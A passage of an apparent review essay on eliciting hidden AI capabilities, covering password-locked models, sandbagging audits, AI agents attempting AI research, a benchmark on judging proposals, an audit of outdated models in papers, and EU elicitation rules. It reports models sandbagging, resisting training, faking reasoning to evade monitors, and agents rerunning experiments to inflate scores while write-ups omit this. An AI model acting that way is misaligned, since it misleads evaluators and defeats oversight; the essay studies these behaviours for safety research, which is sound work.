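They also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations, rewarding only correct answers. This often recovered most of the ability, but did badly on maths when the locked model imitated a very weak model. In one of their methods, the model attempts 640 problems per round and trains on its best 64 answers. If the model gets 10% of the problems right, all 64 answers can be correct. If it gets 0.1% right, about 63 of the 64 are wrong, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

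### The Elicitation Game

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind that was harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked against the harder models. Combining methods seemed to help, but the researchers advised fine-tuning whenever possible.

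Results for steering have been inconsistent. A 2024 workshop version of *The Elicitation Game* had reported that steering did work on multiple-choice questions. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried a different form of steering. They set part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed nudge. This recovered 94–101% of the gap on eleven password-locked models. On three of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%, but it did not work on the harder kind of locked model.

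So the earlier failure came from the particular way of steering. But Le and colleagues measured the honest value by running the locked models with their passwords, which a real evaluator would not have. Their result shows that steering can elicit the ability, but not that an outsider could do it so easily.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, worked without the password. They tested both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. These are the models' scores after elicitation:

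| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Harder, base | Harder, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Adjusting selected internal components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

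On the ordinary locked models, both prompting methods did far better than standard fine-tuning, the reverse of what the 2025 advice would suggest. This is probably because the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. Elsewhere in the study, Niyigaba and colleagues used between four and sixteen, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple choice. The results also varied a lot between runs. For the locked base model, five repeats of fine-tuning all the weights had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so an evaluator who ran it once and saw no improvement would have learned very little.

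### From a failed fine-tuning run to a safety claim

A company would like to be able to argue, "We fine-tuned the model on this dangerous task and it still failed, so it cannot do it." There is a good reason to take this seriously. If a model fails only because it is holding back, training just has to remove that habit, which should take few examples, much as a little fine-tuning removes the refusals that METR counts as spurious failures. But the argument depends on three premises:

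- Good training examples exist for the task in question.
- The model does not resist the training.
- The hiding that researchers train into models resembles hiding that could arise by itself.

Good examples are easy to find for school maths but hard to find for work that no human does well. Teaching a model to imitate people could also lower its score if it has a better strategy than theirs. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) offers a partial solution. Fine-tuning alone, using answers from a moderately weaker model, recovered nearly full performance on competition maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming. When the answers came from a much weaker model, the researchers had to add reinforcement learning afterwards. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit the scoring instead of doing better work.

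The examples also have to cover the task on which the model holds back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a model called Oak that held back only on capture-the-flag exercises. One demonstration of such an exercise raised its score by about 35 percentage points, but training it on other tasks did not help. Suppose an evaluator randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model holds back on only one. There is a 50% chance that this task will be in the test set, in which case the training may never affect it.

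*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some models trained to resist reinforcement learning succeeded, although fine-tuning on examples quickly recovered their abilities. A model could also cooperate during training and hold back afterwards. The recovery in *Removing Sandbagging* depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. An evaluator can partly guard against a model holding back later by measuring its performance during training as well as after it. If the model solves new problems in training, it has shown the ability, even if it fails similar problems later.

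The hardest premise to check is that these test models resemble models whose abilities were not hidden on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later. Le and colleagues built a model that learned through reinforcement learning to sandbag whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, with no password, and recovered 99% of the gap. These results are reassuring because the methods still worked when the hiding arose differently, but in both cases researchers caused it deliberately.

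Elicitation can also succeed on a test model for the wrong reason. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, a forum post, describes models that sandbagged because their instructions told them to. Training recovered their performance by making them worse at following those instructions, which would not help with a model that sandbagged for another reason. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* raises a related concern about *Removing Sandbagging*: sandbagging added by narrow fine-tuning may be more superficial than sandbagging a model learns by itself. The tasks in that study were also short, whereas a long research project offers many more chances to introduce a subtle error.

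No experiment of this kind can test an ability that the researchers don't know how to unlock themselves, because they would have no P to compare with. A high R can also hide a serious gap, since a model that stops holding back on 99 tasks out of 100 will have an excellent average even if the remaining task is the dangerous one.

Repeated failure after fine-tuning is therefore strong evidence that the model lacks the ability when the task is short and there are plenty of good demonstrations, but much weaker evidence when the work is open-ended. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their results apply less to ordinary under-elicitation than to sandbagging. A sandbagging model may have the skill ready to use, while one that has never had a reason to use a skill may need many more examples to show it.

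How much testing is enough also depends on which risk the company wants to rule out. If it is worried about what the model might do by itself once released, password-locked models are a reasonable test of its methods. If it is worried about criminals using the model, its testers also have to match the criminals' resources. When the model's weights are public, even a sound answer holds only until someone publishes a better method.

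### Telling sandbagging from weakness

Recovering a hidden ability has been easier than proving that a model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI and two other organisations, had one team prepare five models, two of which sandbagged, and asked a second team to identify the sandbaggers. The testers first had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers.

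The testers then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and they reached two out of five. A single correct demonstration raised Cedar's scores sharply, which exposed it. The testers ran out of time before they could try the same on Oak's capture-the-flag exercises. Later analysis confirmed that one demonstration of the relevant task restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of the lost performance.

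But honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions after a single demonstration, and the testers still suspected it of sandbagging. Oak gained about 35 points, far more than the 13 it had been hiding, so the demonstration must have taught it something or fixed ordinary under-elicitation. Suspecting an honest model errs on the side of caution if the aim is to support a safety claim, but it is a false alarm if the testers are trying to show that the model is sandbagging.

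The testers also mistook a weak model for a sandbagging one. Yew was an honest model, a copy of a small model they already trusted, padded to look bigger. They put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, partly because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The rules of the game also rewarded confident answers.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on training away possible sandbagging, without first trying to prove it is there. That makes sense for measuring capability, since the evaluator needs the higher score whatever caused the lower one. But a company would still want to know whether its model had deceived it, because deception would affect how far it could trust the model elsewhere.

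Much of the evidence about sandbagging in leading models comes from cases where researchers told them to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that this was true of the paper that first applied the term to AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a less direct experiment, in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and mentioned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than without that condition, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to a model sandbagging on its own, but the researchers still supplied both the goal and the reason to fail.

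Evaluators have several ways to look for sandbagging in current models, none of them dependable:

- They can ask the same question as a formal test and in casual conversation. *Playing Dumb*, a forum post, reports that versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made to sandbag were more than 50% less accurate on the formal wording. This shows that the check can catch some known sandbaggers, but a model that held back in both settings would pass.
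- They can add random noise to a model's weights, which may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the ability. Taylor and colleagues found that this sometimes raised the scores of models that were not holding back.
- They can read a model's reasoning. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a study in which leading models got past such monitoring 16–36% of the time by inventing false reasoning.

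Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check Claude Mythos Preview for sandbagging. According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary, Sonnet read 1,000 test transcripts and scored each from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. For the 597 transcripts on biological tasks, Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which made it easier to distinguish sandbagging from caution. A review like this could catch a model that plans its failures in writing, but it would be less likely to catch one like Cedar, whose transcripts showed the testers nothing suspicious.

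## AI research tasks where failure persisted

Tests for sandbagging look for abilities that a model may be hiding, but in 2026 several teams gave AI agents generous budgets for AI research and saw them fail even though they appeared to try. These failures matter for safety because AI systems that could improve their successors without human help might advance faster than people could check them. A mistaken finding that they can't do this would falsely reassure people.

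### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Their technique had to match the gains from SDPO, a technique that human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU hours, worth thousands of dollars, and worked in a sealed environment with no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results, and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

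On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the gain achieved within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from copying older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

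The agents' write-ups made these results look much better. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted them. Both write-ups also presented their methods at length as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

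The transcripts make it less likely that a poor prompt caused the failure. Both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so they understood what they were supposed to achieve. A stricter instruction might have stopped the reruns and produced more honest write-ups, but it would not have given the models a better training method.

Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it searched the starting code for the name. Its lead over Sol is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at invention. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 scored below the original even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

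Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. That is probably right, but when a model fails despite being given the answer, the test may also be partly at fault. If a skilled engineer with the paper, the same code and the same 3,000 hours couldn't reproduce the full gain either, some of the shortfall would be due to the setup.

The human comparison is also demanding, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas that human researchers try do not become one. The agents' failure to match it shows that they did not do what one successful team did. One method is too little evidence to estimate how often a typical research team would match SDPO with the same budget.

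### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They took the research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent had to answer each question with a paper good enough for such a conference, and the original authors graded the result.

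The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. It ran on OpenClaw, a harness that works with different companies' models. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, further credit for GPUs, its own computer and full web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, and that the writing was dense. The agents had started with research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small datasets, some synthetic and some hand-picked, and presented the lack of an effect as a finding.

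Some of the failures look fixable. Both agents left hours and more than half of the $3,000 unused, and both papers broke the conference's formatting requirements. METR would count stopping early as a spurious failure, but these agents could see their spending and had instructions to use what remained. A harness could reject papers that were too long or submitted too early, but that wouldn't improve the experiments.

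The AI reviewers' feedback is better evidence that the model was at fault. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents therefore had a fair idea of what was wrong, but they responded by adding caveats to their findings. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

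To check whether the OpenClaw harness caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects using GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, with the same time and credit. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so a quirk of one harness is unlikely to have caused them. However, both runs shared the same general instructions and budget.

The study's weak point is its graders, who knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. They may therefore have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the papers were too poor for it to matter. Including papers that human researchers had written in six days would have tested their argument and shown how much people can do in that time.

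Other evidence suggests that original ideas are rare even when agents score well. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts, and judged only three (1.2%) to be novel. But agents trying to raise a score have little reason to do something new if a standard method works, so this is weaker evidence that they lack the ability than failure on a task that requires a new idea would be.

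### Judging research proposals

The original authors could see that the experiments were poorly chosen just by reading the agents' papers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of judgement about proposals for AI safety research.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. They then paired up to discuss the proposals and revised their scores. Each of the benchmark's 92 pairs consists of two proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. That researcher's preference is the correct answer. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with the answer an estimated 77% of the time. The 19 models tested scored between 41% and 60%, and Fable 5 scored highest.

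A small sample, a noisy answer key, a poor prompt and a missing ability could each produce low scores, but they predict different things.

If the sample is too small, scores will scatter widely around their true values. Fable 5 got about 55 of 92 pairs right, so the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 5.1 percentage points

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time. With 19 models guessing independently, there would be a 52% chance that at least one of them did. The 19 scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. To have an 80% chance of telling a true 60% from a coin toss, a test needs roughly 200 pairs.

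The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers exceeds its margin of error of about 13 points, but that margin assumes the pairs are independent, and four of the proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, Fable 5 scores 62% and the researchers about 70%, a gap of 8 points with a margin of error of about 18.

A noisy answer key would lower everyone's score, including the researchers'. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability c, and their errors are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². Setting this to 0.77 gives c ≈ 0.87, so a perfect judge would score only about 87%. Noise of this size explains why nobody gets close to 100%, but not why most models do no better than guessing. Fable 5 also scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where other researchers mostly agreed with the key. The key may still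 reflect a narrow set of tastes, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

If the prompt is at fault, a better one should raise the scores. Baig and colleagues tried giving the models the researchers' scoring guide, examples of past scores, both or neither:

| Model | Neither | Guide only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
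| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

The headline scores come from the "guide only" column, so 60% was not the best result. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 66% with both the guide and the examples. Baig and colleagues chose not to use the examples for the headline scores because models seemed to exploit them, for instance by checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. That would help a model predict the researcher's scores without judging the research any better.

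Other changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. The standard prompt asked models to predict a given researcher's score. When the prompt instead asked for the model's own judgement, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although the guide told them not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding it raised accuracy by 17 points, but that is only about three more correct answers per model. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) similarly found that small changes in the setup could produce very different verdicts.

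If the models lacked the ability, they would score near 50% whatever the prompt and however long they reasoned. Most of the models fit that pattern, but Fable 5 fits it less well because its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. A reader commented on the *TASTE* forum post that neither the researchers nor the models were given enough to work with. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. An hour of reading and searching could help a model find out whether someone had already done the proposed work, which is one of the things judges should penalise under the guide.

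Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest at 41%. On 92 pairs, a score has to fall to about 39% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, so none of the seven was clearly worse than guessing. A score reliably below 50% would be poor evidence that a model lacks the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, because a model without that ability should score 50%. A model that consistently chooses the wrong proposal must be responding to some real difference between the proposals and choosing the opposite of what the researchers preferred.

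The scores also don't show that research judgement improves as models get better at other things. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, while Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released eight months earlier, scored 54%. But *TASTE* used one small set of pairs and one answer key, so it can't show whether the models lack judgement or merely disagree with these ten researchers.

### What it takes to blame the model

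Four kinds of evidence make it more credible that a failure belongs to the model. A large budget makes it less likely that the model simply ran out of time or tokens. Varied setups guard against one bad prompt or harness, and transcripts can reveal a bug or a misunderstanding. A human comparison shows that the task is possible and that the scoring can recognise success. The three studies have different gaps:

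| Evidence | Epoch AI | Kirgis and colleagues | *TASTE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent | 3,000 chip-hours per model | Six days and $3,000 of model credit per paper | Short answers, no web search |
| Varied setups | Models with and without knowledge of SDPO | Second model and harness, on one paper | Several prompts, effort levels and scoring formats |
| Transcripts | Read, and revealed the reruns | Read, and revealed five recurring faults | Short written justifications |
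| Human comparison | One published success | The original authors' papers | Other researchers, on the same proposals |

The study by Kirgis and colleagues provides the strongest evidence for blaming the model, at least for Opus 4.8 and Sol. The agents had ample resources and relevant criticism, and a second harness made little difference. However, the study used only two papers and didn't include a person working under the same limits. Epoch AI's test avoids biased graders by using an objective score, but it needs more inventions to rediscover and a human attempt with the same budget. *TASTE* has the fairest human comparison and the most varied prompts, but it has the least effort per answer and too few independent pairs.

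None of the three establishes a permanent limit, and Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that models' research-related abilities are improving rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models with better harnesses on more papers, and Epoch AI plans to repeat its test with other inventions. But newer models still struggle with some professional work. In November, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models and four others fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work.

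## What published studies disclose about their setup

The teams that gave AI agents research tasks reported their budgets and software, so readers can argue about whether the model or the test was at fault. Most published papers on language models leave out too much for readers to do this. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor audited papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They found that researchers typically test a model well behind the best one available, give few details of how they ran it, and often generalize their results to "AI" as a whole.

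The audit started with 112,303 candidate papers. An AI model from DeepSeek read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a machine-readable copy.

### How far behind the tested models were

To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It works like a method for comparing students who sat different exams, estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

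1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models mean anything.

In the median paper, the strongest model tested was 10.45 points below the best public model of the time. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper was about ten months behind. How much this gap lowers the score depends on the task. Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model at 150 should score 72% on the first and 59% on the second, while a model 10.45 points lower should score 23% and 39%. The two models' scores would barely differ on a task that is far too easy or too hard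 for both.

The size of the gap depends heavily on two assumptions. Most papers don't state when the test took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. If a paper mentioned only "ChatGPT", they assumed it meant GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023.

| Assumption or group of papers | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | 10.45 |
| Test on the day of publication | 14.84 |
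| Test a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 3.52 |
| Leaving out papers that mention an unspecified "ChatGPT" | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |

The gap is positive in every row, but "about ten months" is only one of several defensible estimates. The 3.52-point gap, which comes from 746 papers that record dates, may be smaller because researchers who record dates also choose newer models, or because 180 days is too short a delay to assume for the other papers. Applying the 180-day rule to those 746 papers would help to show which explanation is right. If their gap rose to about 10 points, the rule would be the cause of the difference.

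The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year. (The paper's abstract gives 10.85 for the gap and 5.53 for its growth, which do not match its results section.) The median gap fell from 12.63 points in 2023 to 2.21 in 2024, then rose to 14.01 from 2025 on. In 2023, many researchers tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already available. By 2024, GPT-4 was the most common choice, and few models were much better. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 before. Researchers probably fell further behind mainly because the best models began to improve faster.

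*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, argues that distances on the index depend on modelling assumptions, much as they do for IQ. Growth measured in index points is therefore less certain than a ranking. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the analysis with Chatbot Arena, which rates models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and again found a growing gap. The median gap was 94 points on the Arena's scale, so users would prefer the leading model's answer about 63% of the time, a real difference but a less dramatic one than a fall from 72% to 23%.

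### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

The audit separates three problems: testing an older model, testing a cheaper version when a stronger one is available, and not reporting the settings. Suppose a team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on written medical cases on 1 March 2026. Epoch AI scores Haiku at 143, Claude Opus 4.5 at 150, and the best public model that day, GPT-5.3 Codex, at 156. Of the 13-point gap between Haiku and GPT-5.3 Codex, seven points come from choosing Haiku over Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released six weeks after Haiku. The audit would attribute the other six to age, although about one of them reflects OpenAI's lead over Anthropic that day.

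Among the 4,014 papers whose researchers could have used a stronger model from the same family and period, the median gap between the model they used and the stronger one was 12.63 points. This figure depends heavily on one pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which accounts for 2,588 of those papers. The audit counts models released within 90 days of each other, and its dates put this pair exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's release back one day, to the date OpenAI gives, lowers the median to 8.54. The figure also covers only papers where a stronger model was available, so it doesn't measure how often researchers use a weaker model than they could have.

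Nobody can express the missing settings in index points without knowing what they were, but they can matter as much as the choice of model. On a mock maths competition, Epoch AI recorded 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off and 78% with it on. Few researchers report such details, even in the full text:

| Detail | Share of full texts that include it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
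| Whether reasoning was on (papers on reasoning models) | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Tool use (papers on models that can use tools) | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% |

Some of these omissions are probably harmless, since researchers who gave a model no tools may not have thought that worth mentioning. But readers can't tell those papers from ones where the model searched the web.

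### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general. DeepSeek's model labelled about 42% this way, but they corrected the figure upwards because the model missed roughly a quarter of the cases that human coders identified. In the human-coded sample, the share rose from 42.4% for papers published up to 2024 to 59.9% for later ones.

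A team that has tested a dozen leading models has some grounds for a general conclusion, but the audit counts that conclusion the same way as one based on a single small model.

The audit found no clear difference in model strength between papers with negative and positive conclusions about AI. Those with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the best model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 further away. The lag still matters more for negative findings, because newer models can probably do what an older model could but may also succeed where it failed.

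### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Imagine that the team testing Haiku published this abstract: "AI fails at diagnosis. In 100 written cases, AI named the right condition in only 52." The checklist would require the team to add details such as these:

| Item | What the team might report |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version (core) | Claude Haiku 4.5, with Anthropic's full identifier |
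| 2–3. Provider, access and dates | Anthropic's API, 1 March 2026 |
| 4. Reason for choosing this version | Low cost |
| 5. Scope of the claim (core) | Low-cost models, not the best available |
| 6. Comparison | Three doctors, who averaged 71 on the same cases |
| 7–8. Reasoning mode (core) and effort | Switched off |
| 9–10. Tools and harness | No web search, one message per case |
| 11. Prompting strategy | No worked examples, full prompt in the appendix |
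| 12. Sampling settings and number of runs | Default settings, one run per case |
| 13. Match between conclusion and evidence | No claim about other models or setups |

The abstract could then read: "Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning off and no web search, named the right condition in 52 of 100 written cases in March 2026. Three doctors averaged 71." The result is the same, but readers can now see that a stronger model, or the same model with reasoning on, might do better.

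Under the proposal, journals would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of the three core items, which take about two sentences to report. The specification for VERSIO-AI has a different rule, based on the model version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two. The test date should be a core item because it takes only a few words to report and an editor can check it at a glance. The audit had to rely on the 180-day assumption because the date was missing. An editor needs more judgement to decide whether a claim's scope fits the model.

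A team could complete all 13 disclosure items and still have run a poor test, for example by using a single badly worded prompt, because scores can be sensitive to wording.

### No tests rerun

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies, so they can't say which findings would change with a better model or setup. Haiku's score of 52 might rise to 90 with reasoning turned on, or it might stay at 52 because the written cases left out essential facts.

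They do illustrate how losses could compound, using SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8%, they apply nine downgrades, multiply the share of performance that each one preserves, and arrive at 9.9%, a score no model actually produced. Only three of the downgrades have direct measurements on this benchmark, and all three involve switching to an older model, so they can't isolate the effect of the setup. The other six are estimates based on other published comparisons.

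Multiplying also assumes that the losses are independent. In a simpler version of the calculation, a model keeps 53% of its performance without a good harness and 69% without tools, so multiplying gives 37% without either. But if the model can't use its tools without a good harness, removing the tools as well doesn't lower performance further, and the model keeps 53%.

In the audit, two human coders agreed on a paper's main model only 72% of the time. The audit's protocol required stopping to revise and recheck the method when agreement was that low, but the work continued. Choosing the weakest model listed in each paper instead of the strongest raises the median gap to 14.01, so the coders' disagreement is unlikely to have created the gap.

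### Testing the models people use

A weaker model is sometimes the right one to test, because many people use free or cheap versions and a hospital or school may be unable to pay for anything better. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Instant, the default in free ChatGPT earlier this year, a score of 144, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 Pro. A study of Instant in May 2026 would have been 18 points behind, a much larger gap than the audit's median, but it would have been the right study for finding out what advice free users were getting.

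Gringras and Salahshoor planned to measure the gap again using only reasonably priced models but did not, because they lacked historical prices. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap reflects a sensible focus on affordable models. Cost also limits what researchers can do, since a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a cheaper one from the same company. The audit suggests that funders should pay for access.

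This defence works only for claims about the product that was tested. "Free ChatGPT gives poor advice about chest pain" is a useful finding of this kind, and the existence of a better model doesn't refute it. "AI can't assess chest pain" is a broader claim about capability, and testing a free model is a poor way to support it. The defence is also weak for models that few people still use. Of the papers published in 2025 and early 2026, the audit classed 995 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest mentioned only "ChatGPT", so readers can't tell which product the results describe.

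### Whether disclosure rules would help

VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, and *Frontier Lag* names no journal or conference that requires it. Medicine already has reporting guidelines for AI in clinical trials, diagnostic accuracy studies and prediction models, but Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none covers the most common kind of paper, in which researchers test an off-the-shelf model on a task. STREAM is a similar checklist for AI companies' own model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to recent releases.

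Some indirect evidence suggests that reporting guidelines help. In the audit, 28% of medical papers gave the test date, compared with 5% of coding papers, where reporting conventions vary more. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a review by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. About 97% gave the model version and 51% the date, but only 6% said whether the model had web access. Authors in those journals may be more careful anyway, so the guidelines may not be the reason for the better reporting.

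*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) reviewed papers that introduce agent benchmarks. The original SWE-bench paper got half marks for reporting its model settings, partly because it did not name the software used to run one of its models. The AgentBench paper got full marks for its account of failures, which gives the number of runs in each environment that ended because the model exceeded its context window, used an invalid format, took an invalid action or reached the task limit. Those counts help a reader decide whether to blame the model or the test, but VERSIO-AI has no item for them.

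## What laws and company safety frameworks require

VERSIO-AI asks researchers to disclose how they tested a model. A company releasing a powerful model faces a harder demand, because the model's failure on a dangerous-capability evaluation may be the main evidence that the model is safe enough to release. If the test was too weak, the failure is little evidence of safety. Rules and company policies therefore have to settle who has the burden of proof when it is unclear whether the test was strong enough.

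The most detailed public rules come from the EU. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet their safety duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", for instance by helping people carry out biological attacks or large cyberattacks.

### The EU's standard of elicitation

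Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. Its examples are adjusting the computing budget, rate limits, harness and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It also sets two minimums:

- Evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are testing.
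- They must match the model's expected use, with an equivalent harness or tools. This includes products the company is only considering.

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted the model's reasoning. Under the second rule, a company that plans to sell a model with a harness that keeps its reasoning could not rely on tests run with a harness that deletes it.

Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as what AI companies accept among themselves, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. A company therefore can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its rivals' tests are equally weak.

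The Code is much vaguer about the people who might misuse a model. For theft of a model's weights, it describes the outside attackers a company should consider as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it gives no such figures for elicitation. At the average of $10 that AISI paid for runs with a 50-million-token limit, €1 million would buy roughly 100,000 runs. Because the company writes the misuse scenario, it can assume a lone amateur or a group like this one, and that choice will lead to very different tests.

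The Code is more specific about what evaluators need. They should have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, engineers to fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores (METR would call these spurious failures), and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas METR had about ten days with o1-preview.

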